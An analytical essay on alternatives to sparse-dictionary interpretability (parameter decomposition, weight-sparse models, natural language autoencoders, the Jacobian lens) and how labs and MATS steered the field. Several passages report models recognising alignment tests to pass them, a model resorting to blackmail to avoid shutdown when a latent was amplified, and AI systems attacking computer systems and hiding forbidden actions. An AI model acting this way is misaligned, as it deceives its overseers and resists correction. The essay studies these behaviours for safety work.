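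The decomposition is still far from exact. Running only the subcomponents with non-zero importance raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level the original model had reached after 12% of its training compute. The adversary can also still find removals that break the decomposition. After 20 search steps, the removals it found changed the model's predictions moderately (a KL divergence of 0.83), but after 320 steps the divergence was 40.2. Some sensitivity is acceptable, because a finely tuned adversary can exploit harmless noise, but Bushnaq and colleagues think much better robustness is possible.

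In one of the VPD tests, a rise in loss of about 5%, from 2.71 to 2.84, was equivalent to losing 73% of the training compute. The 2.9% rise in Qwen's loss in the neuron result may therefore be more serious than it sounds, although the two models are very different.

VPD balanced sparsity and accuracy better than per-layer and cross-layer transcoders when each method used its usual training objective. That advantage disappeared when all three methods used the same objective, although VPD's results depended less on the choice of objective. VPD also showed less feature splitting, where one general latent splits into many specialised ones as a dictionary grows.

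VPD used about 13 billion tokens, 26 times as many as the transcoders in the comparison. The helper is a transformer wider than the model. If it also has four layers, it has roughly 340 million parameters, five times as many as the model. By a rough count, the decomposition took about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, including the repeated runs for the adversary. That is only 50 H100-hours, or $150, but over three times the compute used to train the model. By contrast, a basic SAE suite for a 27-billion-parameter model takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train that model.

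Nobody knows how VPD's cost would grow on larger models. If the number of tokens stayed the same and the cost per token rose in proportion to parameter count, one run on a 27-billion-parameter model would cost about $60,000. A researcher would probably need several runs, since Bushnaq and colleagues found that at least three settings usually need extensive tuning.

### Can parameter decomposition scale?

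In May 2026, a LessWrong post about the work, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The first outside test on larger models was discouraging. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three models, using 2 billion tokens per matrix. To measure interpretability, they showed a language model four examples that activated one subcomponent and one from another subcomponent, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20.

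| Model | VPD | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.22 | 0.57 |

Their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), differs from VPD in two ways. It checks each component at the output of its own weight matrix, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers. It also ties each component to one latent of a feature dictionary trained at the same time, so the component is active only when that latent is.

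Removing ASPD components also had more precise effects than removing VPD components. On Qwen3 8B, removing the ASPD components linked to one target feature produced a change 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as removing random ones did, compared with 0.9 times for VPD. Cao and colleagues then used ASPD to split all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components, and found the parts of a well-known circuit for predicting which of two people a sentence should name next.

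The comparison doesn't show that VPD can't scale. Cao and colleagues were testing a competitor's method, and they applied it to one matrix at a time, although Bushnaq and colleagues had designed it for whole models. Adding the local training signal to VPD raised its scores only slightly, to 0.25 on Gemma and 0.24 on Qwen.

ASPD may be easier to scale, but it is less of a rival to feature dictionaries. Its shared encoder is a BatchTopK encoder, a type also used in SAEs, and Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their framework. If SAEs merge "red" and "triangle" into one latent, ASPD could tie a weight component to that latent. A field that used only SAEs and ASPD could therefore still make the same error.

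VPD instead assumes that the parts of a network add up to its weights, which could also be wrong. In a post about earlier versions of the method, stefanhex gave a counterexample. Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, at 120 degrees to one another, and a weight matrix multiplies every input by 5. The matrix would seem to have one part per feature, each multiplying its own direction by 5. Because the directions overlap, these parts add up to a matrix that multiplies everything by 7.5. Shrinking each part by a third corrects the sum, but each part then multiplies its feature by only 3.3 instead of 5.

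### Training models with sparse weights

Researchers can also train a new network to be easier to decompose. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code at OpenAI. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer entries, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in their sparsest models. Each neuron then had few enough connections for a person to follow.

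The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance above a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

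The researchers also used a circuit to predict a model's mistakes. The model computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure they had not yet seen is stronger evidence for the circuit than a plausible description of it.

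The method's main drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues would like to build interpretable models as capable as GPT-3. At the prices assumed for dictionaries, 100 times GPT-3's training compute would cost about $67 million, and 1,000 times would cost $670 million. Better algorithms could lower these figures, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models will probably never be as efficient as ordinary ones. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues wrote that it was still difficult to keep these models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

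A sparse model is also a different model from the one people use. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. Each bridge is a kind of SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so this rival method, too, uses ideas from dictionary learning when researchers apply it to an existing model.

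OpenAI released the weights of its sparse models and the circuits it found in them, so outsiders can study both without paying for the training. Bridging a sparse model to a frontier model would require the frontier model's weights. Gao and colleagues suggest limiting the cost by covering only a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) replace the dictionary with ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They start with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from that text alone.

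At first, the verbaliser can't interpret activations, so the researchers train both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the original passages. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for text that helps the reconstructor, but no part of training directly rewards the text for being true. The pair explained about 30–40% of the variance in the activations after training on the summaries, and 60–80% after reinforcement learning.

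The method helped Anthropic examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. NLA explanations suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user's first language was Russian, which led researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the replies into English. In a separate test, agents had to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. Agents with NLAs could do so even without seeing the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help.

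NLA explanations can also contain false details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, an explanation might include a king whom the passage never mentions. The verbaliser is a whole language model, so it may infer details that the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually fit the passage's general theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens.

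For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 H100-hours. That comes to about $1,700 for a single layer, not counting the earlier stage. The method is also slow to use, because explaining each activation takes about 500 tokens. A 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million, and the researchers found longer transcripts impractical.

Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed something like an NLA in 2023, and Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time as Anthropic. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented Anthropic's version while in its fellowship program. Anthropic released its training code and finished NLAs for several open models, which a Hacker News comment listed as Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. Lin and Chanin announced a collaboration with Anthropic that lets people try them on Neuronpedia. Outsiders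 can therefore use the method easily, but making an NLA for a new large model takes a multi-GPU server and experience with reinforcement learning.

### Reading layers with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens takes far less compute. It is based on a simple question: if we nudge an activation in some middle layer, how does the final layer usually change? For layer ℓ, the answer is a matrix:

Jℓ = average of ∂(final activation) / ∂(activation at layer ℓ)

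The average covers many token positions and prompts. Multiplying an activation by Jℓ and then by the model's output matrix scores each token in the vocabulary. If a direction in layer 20 usually makes the model more likely to output "rabbit" later, the lens will show "rabbit" when an activation points that way, even if the next word is something else.

Calculating Jℓ directly takes one backward pass for each dimension of the final activation, and the same passes give the result for every layer. For a model with 27 billion parameters and 5,120 dimensions, using 250 prompts of 128 tokens would take about 6 H100-hours and cost less than $20.

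Outsiders took up the lens quickly. In *J-space, open models*, Elie, who is not an expert in the field, describes experiments on six open models that an AI agent ran almost autonomously. Elie would never have had the time to run them by hand. Two separate fits of the lens to the same model had a similarity of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match, while fits to different models had similarities of 0.5 to 0.7.

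The experiments also qualified one of Anthropic's ideas. The company had described the middle layers as a workspace that holds things in mind, so a nudge there might have a lasting effect on the output. With 128-token passages, the effect seemed to level off. After 96 tokens it was still 56% as strong as after 12. When Elie's agent repeated the test in one model with 4,096-token passages, the effect fell to 26% and kept declining. Early layers had the longest-lasting effects. A program designed and ran most of this work, so experts should check it, and Elie has published the data they would need.

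Others have improved the lens. The R-lens, posted on LessWrong, changes the gradient calculation. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) added this change to their J++ lens, a project from Anthropic's fellowship program. The J++ lens sorts a layer's activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard clusters with poor readouts. In their tests, it was better at finding the intermediate ideas in a model's reasoning. They released the code and the finished lenses.

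NLAs and Jacobian lenses read out what an activation contains but do not list a model's parts. An NLA can indicate that a model is planning to end a line with "rabbit", but it can't identify which components produced the plan, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that it gives no insight into the algorithms a model uses. The lens produces a direction for each token, and Elie calls the set of directions a dictionary, but its entries come from the model's vocabulary. The number of entries is a poor guide to the model's structure, since 4,096 of them occupied only 200 to 600 effective dimensions. These methods can replace feature dictionaries for some purposes, such as auditing a model, but not for tracing a computation step by step.

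### Costs and makers compared

The costs below are estimates of what an outsider would pay for computing at $3 per H100-hour. They leave out wages and failed experiments.

| Method | Cost | Largest model tried | Main makers | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | $130 to run Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 10 billion tokens, plus the agents | Trillions of parameters, in Cammarata's audits; 35 billion for Tigges and colleagues | Goodfire; Arora and colleagues | Weights |
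| Parameter decomposition (VPD) | $150 for a 67-million-parameter model | 67 million parameters as a whole; one matrix of an 8-billion-parameter model | Goodfire, with MATS and an independent researcher | Weights |
| Parameter decomposition (ASPD) | Not reported | GPT-2 small as a whole; one matrix of an 8-billion-parameter model | University of Florida | Weights |
| Weight-sparse models | 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an ordinary model | Tens of millions of non-zero weights | OpenAI | None for a new model; weights to bridge to an existing one |
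| Natural language autoencoders | $1,700 for one layer of Gemma 3 27B, plus the first training stage | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic; Chalnev | Weights |
| Jacobian lens | Under $20 for a 27-billion-parameter model | Claude models; about 280 billion parameters among open models | Anthropic; outside users | Weights |

The methods that need the least compute have been used on the largest models, but the two that divide a network most thoroughly, VPD and weight-sparse training, have been used only on small ones. Anyone who wants a full list of a large model's parts today therefore has to choose between feature dictionaries and neurons, and a list of neurons leaves out attention and the residual stream.

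The alternatives come largely from organisations that also make dictionaries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Goodfire all trained SAEs for large models before they worked on the alternatives. Google and Alibaba have publicly released large suites of dictionaries but lead none of the work on alternatives.

People also move between these organisations and take ideas with them. Cammarata went from OpenAI to Goodfire. Dan Mossing worked on sparse models at OpenAI and then on NLAs at Anthropic. Lee Sharkey and colleagues did much of the earlier work on parameter decomposition at Apollo Research before moving to Goodfire. Bart Bussmann, who helped show that SAEs don't find a unique set of parts, co-wrote the VPD paper through MATS, a research mentorship program.

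This is evidence against the simplest version of the monoculture argument. The companies that trained the best-known dictionaries kept looking for other methods, and some of the strongest criticism of dictionaries has come from the companies' own staff. But it also means a few companies' decisions could slow work on several rival methods at once. Goodfire matters most because it leads the work on both neurons and VPD, the two approaches that depend least on sparse dictionary learning when researchers apply them to existing models.

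Outsiders can continue some of this work without the companies. A university group adapted parameter decomposition within months of the VPD paper, and people with no connection to Anthropic extended the Jacobian lens. Neuronpedia lists OpenAI's sparse models alongside its SAEs.

Researchers can test an NLA on Gemma 3 27B and measure how often its output contains invented details, but they can't check the output of Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 because that model is closed. For closed models, switching from dictionaries to another method would not make researchers less dependent on the developer.

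## What the labs say they will work on

Outside researchers depend on developers for access to closed models and for the largest dictionaries, so a developer's change of plan can affect research far outside the company. In 2025 and 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and towards safety problems they could work on immediately. During the same period, Alibaba began working on dictionaries and OpenAI held talks about buying Goodfire. The labs have explained their reasons fairly openly, but there is much less evidence about whether other researchers followed them.

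### Google DeepMind cuts back

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". Their post centred on the test in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting harmful requests. In an exchange that Marks copied to the forum LessWrong, a member of the team gave further reasons for the decision. SAEs had failed at several other practical uses, including unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model, and had shown many faults, such as absorption and missing features. Their few successes seemed niche or contrived, or amounted only to discovering things. The team member argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, finding good uses for them should not have been so hard.

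Cost also counted against SAEs, even at a company that could easily afford to train them. Another member of the team still thought SAEs could suggest hypotheses about a model's behaviour, but doubted they did this better than techniques without a large up-front cost.

Marks accepted much of this but thought some of the evidence counted against interpretability in general. In one exercise, researchers had to discover a model's hidden objective, and searching the training data by meaning worked well without looking inside the model. Marks took this to show that the problem was easier than people had realised, which left less for any interpretability method to contribute. Linear probes also matched SAEs at finding misleading correlations in data, but probes use a model's activations too, so that result counted mainly against SAEs.

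People had also wanted different things from SAEs. Many hoped for what Marks called "enumerative safety", a plan that requires a complete and accurate account of what a model computes. Marks had never expected that much, and so had less reason to be disappointed. Whether a lab drops a method therefore depends on the lab's goals as well as the experimental results.

The experiments were also not entirely independent of one another. Smith and colleagues cited parallel work, and DeepMind staff had helped with a probing study that came out at about the same time. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how, in that study, promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative. The researchers had "really wanted SAEs to win", which makes it less likely that they gave up too easily.

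### The pragmatic program

By September 2025, the team had doubts about more than SAEs. Robert Wiblin introduced an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Neel Nanda by summarizing Nanda's view that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

On 1 December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks and would instead choose problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI turns out well. Each project needs a proxy task, an objective test where success would convince the researchers that they had come closer to their real goal. They also recommend using the simplest method that works.

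In their main example, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When a team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a steering vector for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed out that simple steering had been more effective here than complex methods.

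Nanda and colleagues used their own work on SAEs as a cautionary example. They had spent much of 2024 on it and had measured progress by how well an SAE combined low reconstruction error with sparsity. New designs scored better, but nobody could say how much error was acceptable or what a better score would let a researcher do. The team had hoped that SAEs would give an interpretable representation of any activation, but six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity*, it had learned little about whether they could. The team learned far more from its probing test, because that test could prove a prediction wrong.

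This is partly a criticism of how the team managed its research, and researchers could make the same mistake with any decomposition. Someone could spend a year improving VPD's trade-off between sparsity and accuracy without finding out what VPD is good for.

Nanda and colleagues argued that more researchers who shared their goals, in universities as well as companies, should become pragmatic, and wrote "we call on people to join us". But they also wrote that they could not rule out success for more ambitious approaches and were not asking for such work to stop.

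One commenter objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important discoveries, because nobody can predict how such discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have predicted the effects of their theories before developing them. A DeepMind-style test would also favour methods that already work on large models. VPD, which nobody has applied to the whole of a large model, would probably fail most safety tasks today, even if it later proves useful. Another commenter, a long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability, thought the whole outcome was foreseeable and blamed a culture that had let one approach be "so dominant for years".

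### Why the team released Gemma Scope 2 anyway

In the same month, the team released Gemma Scope 2 and wrote that it was "less excited" about new SAE architectures. Callum McDougall and Arthur Conmy worked on both Gemma Scope 2 and the pragmatic program, so this was not a disagreement between two groups at the company.

The decisions are consistent because DeepMind had cut back on inventing better SAEs, whereas Gemma Scope 2 trained SAEs with existing methods, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. The team also still believed that SAEs were good for discovering unexpected things in a model, and a suite that people can browse serves that purpose well. Once Google had paid for the training, the up-front cost no longer gave outsiders a reason to avoid SAEs. The team must also have begun so large a project well before December, when much of the money needed to finish it had already been spent.

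The many ready-made dictionaries for Gemma 3 give outside researchers a strong incentive to keep using the current designs, but one of the few teams with the experience to fix those designs at scale has turned to other problems. The dictionaries will also become less useful as Gemma 3 becomes outdated. Whether Google trains dictionaries for later Gemma models will indicate how much it supports outside users better than what it wrote in 2025.

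### Alibaba treats dictionaries as development tools

By contrast, Alibaba's Qwen Team presented its new suite in 2026 as a set of tools for developing language models. In one example, it suppressed a latent for Chinese to stop a model from mixing languages.

The disagreement with DeepMind is smaller than it looks, because both teams judge dictionaries by their practical value, though for different uses. DeepMind's test required a reliable classifier, while a developer who wants to stop a model from unexpectedly switching to Chinese needs only one latent that works.

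By DeepMind's standards, though, this example needs a comparison. A steering vector made from Chinese and English text might stop the mixing just as well with a fraction of the resources. If it did, the main reason to use the suite would be to find problems that a developer doesn't know about in advance, which is also where DeepMind's researchers thought SAEs were most useful.

### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

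OpenAI became more interested in interpretability after its own systems caused trouble. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, published in November 2026, reports that staff struggled that summer to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, whose backers include Anthropic.

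*The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, a newsletter from The Information, describes the talks as being about a possible acquisition or partnership. Altman took a particular interest in Nick Cammarata's work. Cammarata wants researchers to study a network's neurons and circuits directly, with many AI agents running the experiments. Cammarata describes the alternative as designing ever more sophisticated reconstruction objectives while usually ignoring the original network.

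An acquisition would have given OpenAI control of the group that leads work on both neurons and VPD. The group would have gained a frontier model to study and plenty of computing power. Other researchers might have lost a source of published methods, although OpenAI released its weight-sparse models.

The public announcement that followed was more modest. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of its models, alongside Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. This may be the partnership that came out of the talks, or OpenAI may have arranged it separately.

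The assessors work in a secure environment at OpenAI, under rules about publication, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. If they can read activations there, Goodfire could apply its own methods to a closed frontier model, which outsiders can rarely do. But Goodfire would depend for this access on OpenAI, which had recently considered buying it, and Goodfire also has a financial tie to one of OpenAI's main competitors. Its findings will be easier to trust if it can publish unwelcome ones.

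### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic had been the best-known advocate of reverse-engineering neural networks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that looking inside models might let people systematically block all jailbreaks and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. Achieving goals like these requires a fairly complete account of the model.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding networks fully "by decomposing them into interpretable components". Over the previous year, its priorities had "shifted substantially" towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

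Two of Lindsey's reasons come from the behaviour of recent models. The first is that people may soon learn less from reading a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes it more urgent to monitor what happens inside the model. The second is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time and what in its situation influenced its decision.

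The team has kept some basic science on how models think and generalise from their training. It also wants to describe a model's thinking at several levels of abstraction, which allows for methods that don't list a network's parts.

Dictionaries have remained in use during the change. In May 2026, three members of the team published a way to tell apart latents that look alike, in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026). They started with two latents from a cross-layer transcoder that both responded to the word "green" and to text about the colour. When they asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first latent changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second latent fed into later latents for the numerical codes that web designers use for colours. When the researchers asked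 for the code for green and suppressed this latent, the model gave the code for blue.

They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar latents. In each group, only one latent affected the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the text that most strongly activated each latent. Adding the later latents that each one fed into improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the output words that each latent promoted improved it to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, but the score of 0.457 should worry anyone who labels latents in a released dictionary by reading their top examples.

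The same team applied the method to a safety test in which an AI assistant can use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses. Of several latents related to desperation, only one had connections suggesting that the model would act on the feeling instead of discussing it. Amplifying that latent, but not the others, made the model resort to blackmail.

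A month later, *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) reported a new kind of SAE from Anthropic's fellowship program and called SAEs "a valuable tool". Both projects fall within the year in which Lindsey places the shift. Anthropic's team seems to have stopped treating full decomposition as the main goal while still using dictionaries where they help.

### Did the evidence move the labs, or did they move together?

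When a field works properly, researchers drop a method after it fails fair tests, and DeepMind's decision in 2025 is a good example. The team made a prediction, published a result that contradicted it, and gave enough detail for other researchers to challenge the conclusion.

Anthropic's change fits less well. The growing difficulty of monitoring models and the need to investigate incidents are reasons to work on something urgent, but they aren't evidence that decomposition fails. Both would apply even if the work were going well. A large lab can therefore stop supporting a method even if no experiment has shown that it fails. VPD and other slow projects could lose support in the same way, since they can't yet help with an incident involving a frontier model.

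The labs may instead be moving as a group, which would be less reassuring. Anthropic's shift came in the year after DeepMind published its program, which suggests that DeepMind influenced it. But DeepMind had built that program around an example from Lindsey's team, so the influence ran in both directions. The two companies also face similar problems, such as models that recognise when someone is testing them, and could have reached the same conclusion independently.

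Two leading teams appear to have changed direction for overlapping reasons, but not as part of an industry-wide shift. Alibaba is the clearest counterexample to such a shift. OpenAI does not fit neatly either, since it trained weight-sparse models in 2025 and in 2026 considered buying a company that studies neurons.

What the teams stop providing matters more to researchers who depend on the labs than why the teams moved. Anyone can still download Gemma Scope 2 and run it on new text, but released dictionaries will gradually become less useful as models without dictionaries replace the ones that have them. Anthropic never released its large dictionaries, so outsiders lose no files from its shift, but it could now share fewer of the training methods that Goodfire and others have borrowed. Alibaba's suite partly makes up for these losses because it covers Qwen3.5 models, but it has no transcoders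 for tracing computations.

### Do outside researchers follow?

A lab's statement is evidence of what the lab intends to do. To find out whether it affects other researchers, we would need to compare what they did before and after it. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for any of these statements.

A useful count of SAE papers would track their share of all interpretability papers, because the field is growing. If the number of interpretability papers doubled from 500 to 1,000 a year while the share that used SAEs fell from 40% to 20%, there would be 200 SAE papers in both years, and the raw count would not show the decline. The count should also separate authors at the labs from everyone else and allow several months for projects already under way.

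Even then, other events would make the result hard to interpret. DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from SAE research within days of Anthropic's work on cross-layer transcoders, which gave people a different reason to stop using ordinary SAEs. DeepMind published the pragmatic program in the same month as Gemma Scope 2, which made SAEs easier to use. Anthropic's statement of December 2026 is too recent to have had a measurable effect.

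The available signs are mixed, but outside work on SAEs clearly did not stop. In February 2026, almost a year after DeepMind's announcement, Korznikov and colleagues cited "a growing number of negative results in downstream tasks" as a reason to test SAEs against random baselines. In June, He, Wang and colleagues published a new suite of SAEs they had trained for Qwen models. These examples show that some researchers carried on, but not whether SAEs' share of the field rose or fell.

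There are also signs that DeepMind's way of thinking has spread. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, has a category for pragmatic interpretability and estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on it. But some of the work in that category came before DeepMind's program, including Anthropic's study of hidden objectives, which Marks was discussing in March 2025. The label may therefore cover existing projects as well as new ones it inspired. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post critical of the pragmatic view, Yogesh reports "seeing more of" it lately, though this is one person's impression.

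The Jacobian lens is the most visible case of outsiders taking up a lab's idea, and they soon produced improvements such as the R-lens. Anthropic's reputation probably helped, but the lens also spread because it takes few resources to use. No one has had the same chance to adopt VPD on a large model, so its slower spread doesn't show that researchers follow the labs' priorities.

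## What funders and mentorship programs support

Researchers outside the labs often learn interpretability in a mentorship program and then pay for their work with grants. If mentors or grant-makers prefer one decomposition method, they can pass that preference on to many researchers. At MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with established ones, the share of interpretability papers involving dictionaries rose from one in seven to nearly two in three within a year. But two large funders, Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, did not favour SAEs in their recent calls for proposals. Coefficient Giving invited alternatives, and Schmidt Sciences wanted practical results from any method.

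### How MATS chooses mentors and fellows

MATS fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, and some stay on for another 6 to 12 months. They apply to streams, each led by one or more mentors and based on those mentors' research agenda. MATS compares this to applying to PhD supervisors. Fellows therefore choose their projects within limits that their mentors largely set.

For the Winter 2024–25 program, MATS described a "chain of trust" in which its staff choose advisors, the advisors' ratings determine most of the mentors, the mentors choose fellows, and the fellows often choose specific projects. Twelve advisors rated 87 prospective mentors on a scale from 1 to 10. As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted anyone with an average of at least 7, and it accepted some people between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied. Suppose a prospective mentor proposes an unusual decomposition and gets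 a 9 from one advisor and a 5 from each of two others. The average is 6.3, so this person would get a place only if the staff wanted more varied research.

The advisors included Neel Nanda, a researcher known for work on SAEs, and Lee Sharkey, a leading developer of weight decomposition. Advisors had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored their ratings of themselves.

In MATS's Winter 2023–24 program, 52% of the fellows' presentations featured interpretability, and MATS planned to reduce "such a large interpretability dominance". It had about 60 fellows when the whole field had about 500 technical researchers, and it feared that supporting too many mentors with one style of research might accidentally steer the field. A year later, it accepted 7 of 24 prospective interpretability mentors (29%), compared with 31 of 62 in its other tracks (50%). This selection limits how much interpretability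 research MATS supports, but it doesn't stop one method from dominating that research.

The program's computing budget also affects which methods are practical. MATS arranges $8,000 of computing a month for each fellow who stays on. At the prices assumed earlier, one month's allowance would pay for ten basic SAE suites for a 27-billion-parameter model. A single VPD run on the same model might use up more than seven months' allowance. A fellow who wants to study a fairly large model therefore has a financial reason to choose dictionaries, neurons or the Jacobian lens, even if the mentor has no preference.

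### Counting the papers

MATS publishes lists of its fellows' papers by cohort, and the table covers the three cohorts from summer 2023 to summer 2024. A paper counts as interpretability if its abstract is mainly about how networks work internally or how to study that. It counts as a dictionary paper if SAEs or transcoders are its subject or main tool. The lists don't name a mentor for each paper, so the last two columns instead count papers co-written by Nanda or Arthur Conmy, who both work at Google DeepMind.

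| Cohort | Papers listed | Interpretability | Using dictionaries | Interpretability, with Nanda or Conmy | Of these, using dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 18 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 19 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Summer 2024 | 35 | 17 | 11 | 9 | 7 |

The share of papers using dictionaries rose from 14% to 65% in a year. Nanda and Conmy account for much of the rise. In summer 2024, seven of the nine papers that Nanda or Conmy co-wrote used dictionaries, as did four of the eight that neither co-wrote. This difference could easily be luck. If all 17 papers had been equally likely to use dictionaries, Nanda and Conmy would have had seven or more of the 11 dictionary papers about a quarter of the time.

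MATS did not get the method from Google. All five of Nanda's papers in the summer 2023 list of MATS papers used other approaches, such as working out the role of a single attention head. Hoagy Cunningham, a MATS fellow, wrote the list's one SAE paper with Sharkey and others. It appeared in September 2023, ten months before Gemma Scope, and now has more than 1,000 citations. At least one of Sharkey, Nanda and Conmy co-wrote 12 of the 15 dictionary papers in the table, so a few mentors were involved in most of this work, though they came from different organisations.

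Other approaches continued alongside SAEs. MATS's winter list includes a study in which Adam Shai and colleagues looked for geometric patterns in a transformer's activations that match its estimates about the process generating its data. Another paper used singular learning theory, which studies how many different settings of a network's weights give the same behaviour, to look for better ways to divide a network. In the summer 2024 cohort, two fellows worked with Sharkey on bilinear MLPs, a type of layer simple enough to analyse directly from its weights.

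Some dictionary papers are unfavourable to dictionaries. Leask and colleagues' study of canonical units is one of the 11 from summer 2024. In another, fellows working with Conmy used SAEs to remove dangerous biological knowledge from Gemma models. When they removed several topics at once, the side effects were similar to or worse than those of an existing method. The lists also leave out projects that never became papers, so they don't show how many fellows tried a rival method and gave up.

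Of the 20 newest papers that MATS listed in early December 2026, none mentions SAEs in its abstract, and only about three are mainly about a network's internals. Most are about topics such as the safety of AI agents or the detection of hidden training runs. Interpretability research in general, not just work on dictionaries, appears to have become less common at MATS.

### What former fellows did next

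Several of Nanda's fellows later built the tools that made dictionaries easy to use. Joseph Bloom wrote SAELens and now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, according to MATS. Adam Karvonen built the benchmark suite SAEBench, according to MATS's *Adam Karvonen*, and later trained SAEs for Qwen models. Callum McDougall, a fellow in 2023, helped make Gemma Scope 2. A co-founder of Decode Research, which distributes many dictionaries, was in the summer 2024 cohort of MATS.

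Other fellows moved to rival methods. Curt Tigges worked with Nanda in 2023 on how models represent sentiment and later led Goodfire's tests of neurons. Bart Bussmann helped invent BatchTopK, now a common SAE design, then co-wrote the VPD paper. Sviatoslav Chalnev used SAEs to improve steering before developing a method much like Anthropic's natural language autoencoders. Kola Ayonrinde wrote two SAE papers in the summer 2024 cohort and later worked on the J++ lens.

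These are selected examples, and a full survey of former fellows might find that most stayed with the method they first learned. Still, working with dictionaries seems to have helped prepare some fellows to develop alternatives, since someone who has spent months training SAEs knows their faults well.

### One mentor's change of mind

Nanda has worked with about 60 fellows, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*. MATS had about the same number in its whole Winter 2023–24 cohort, so he is an unusually influential mentor. He and his fellows wrote some of the best-known criticisms of SAEs together, which suggests that he has not used this position to protect SAEs from criticism.

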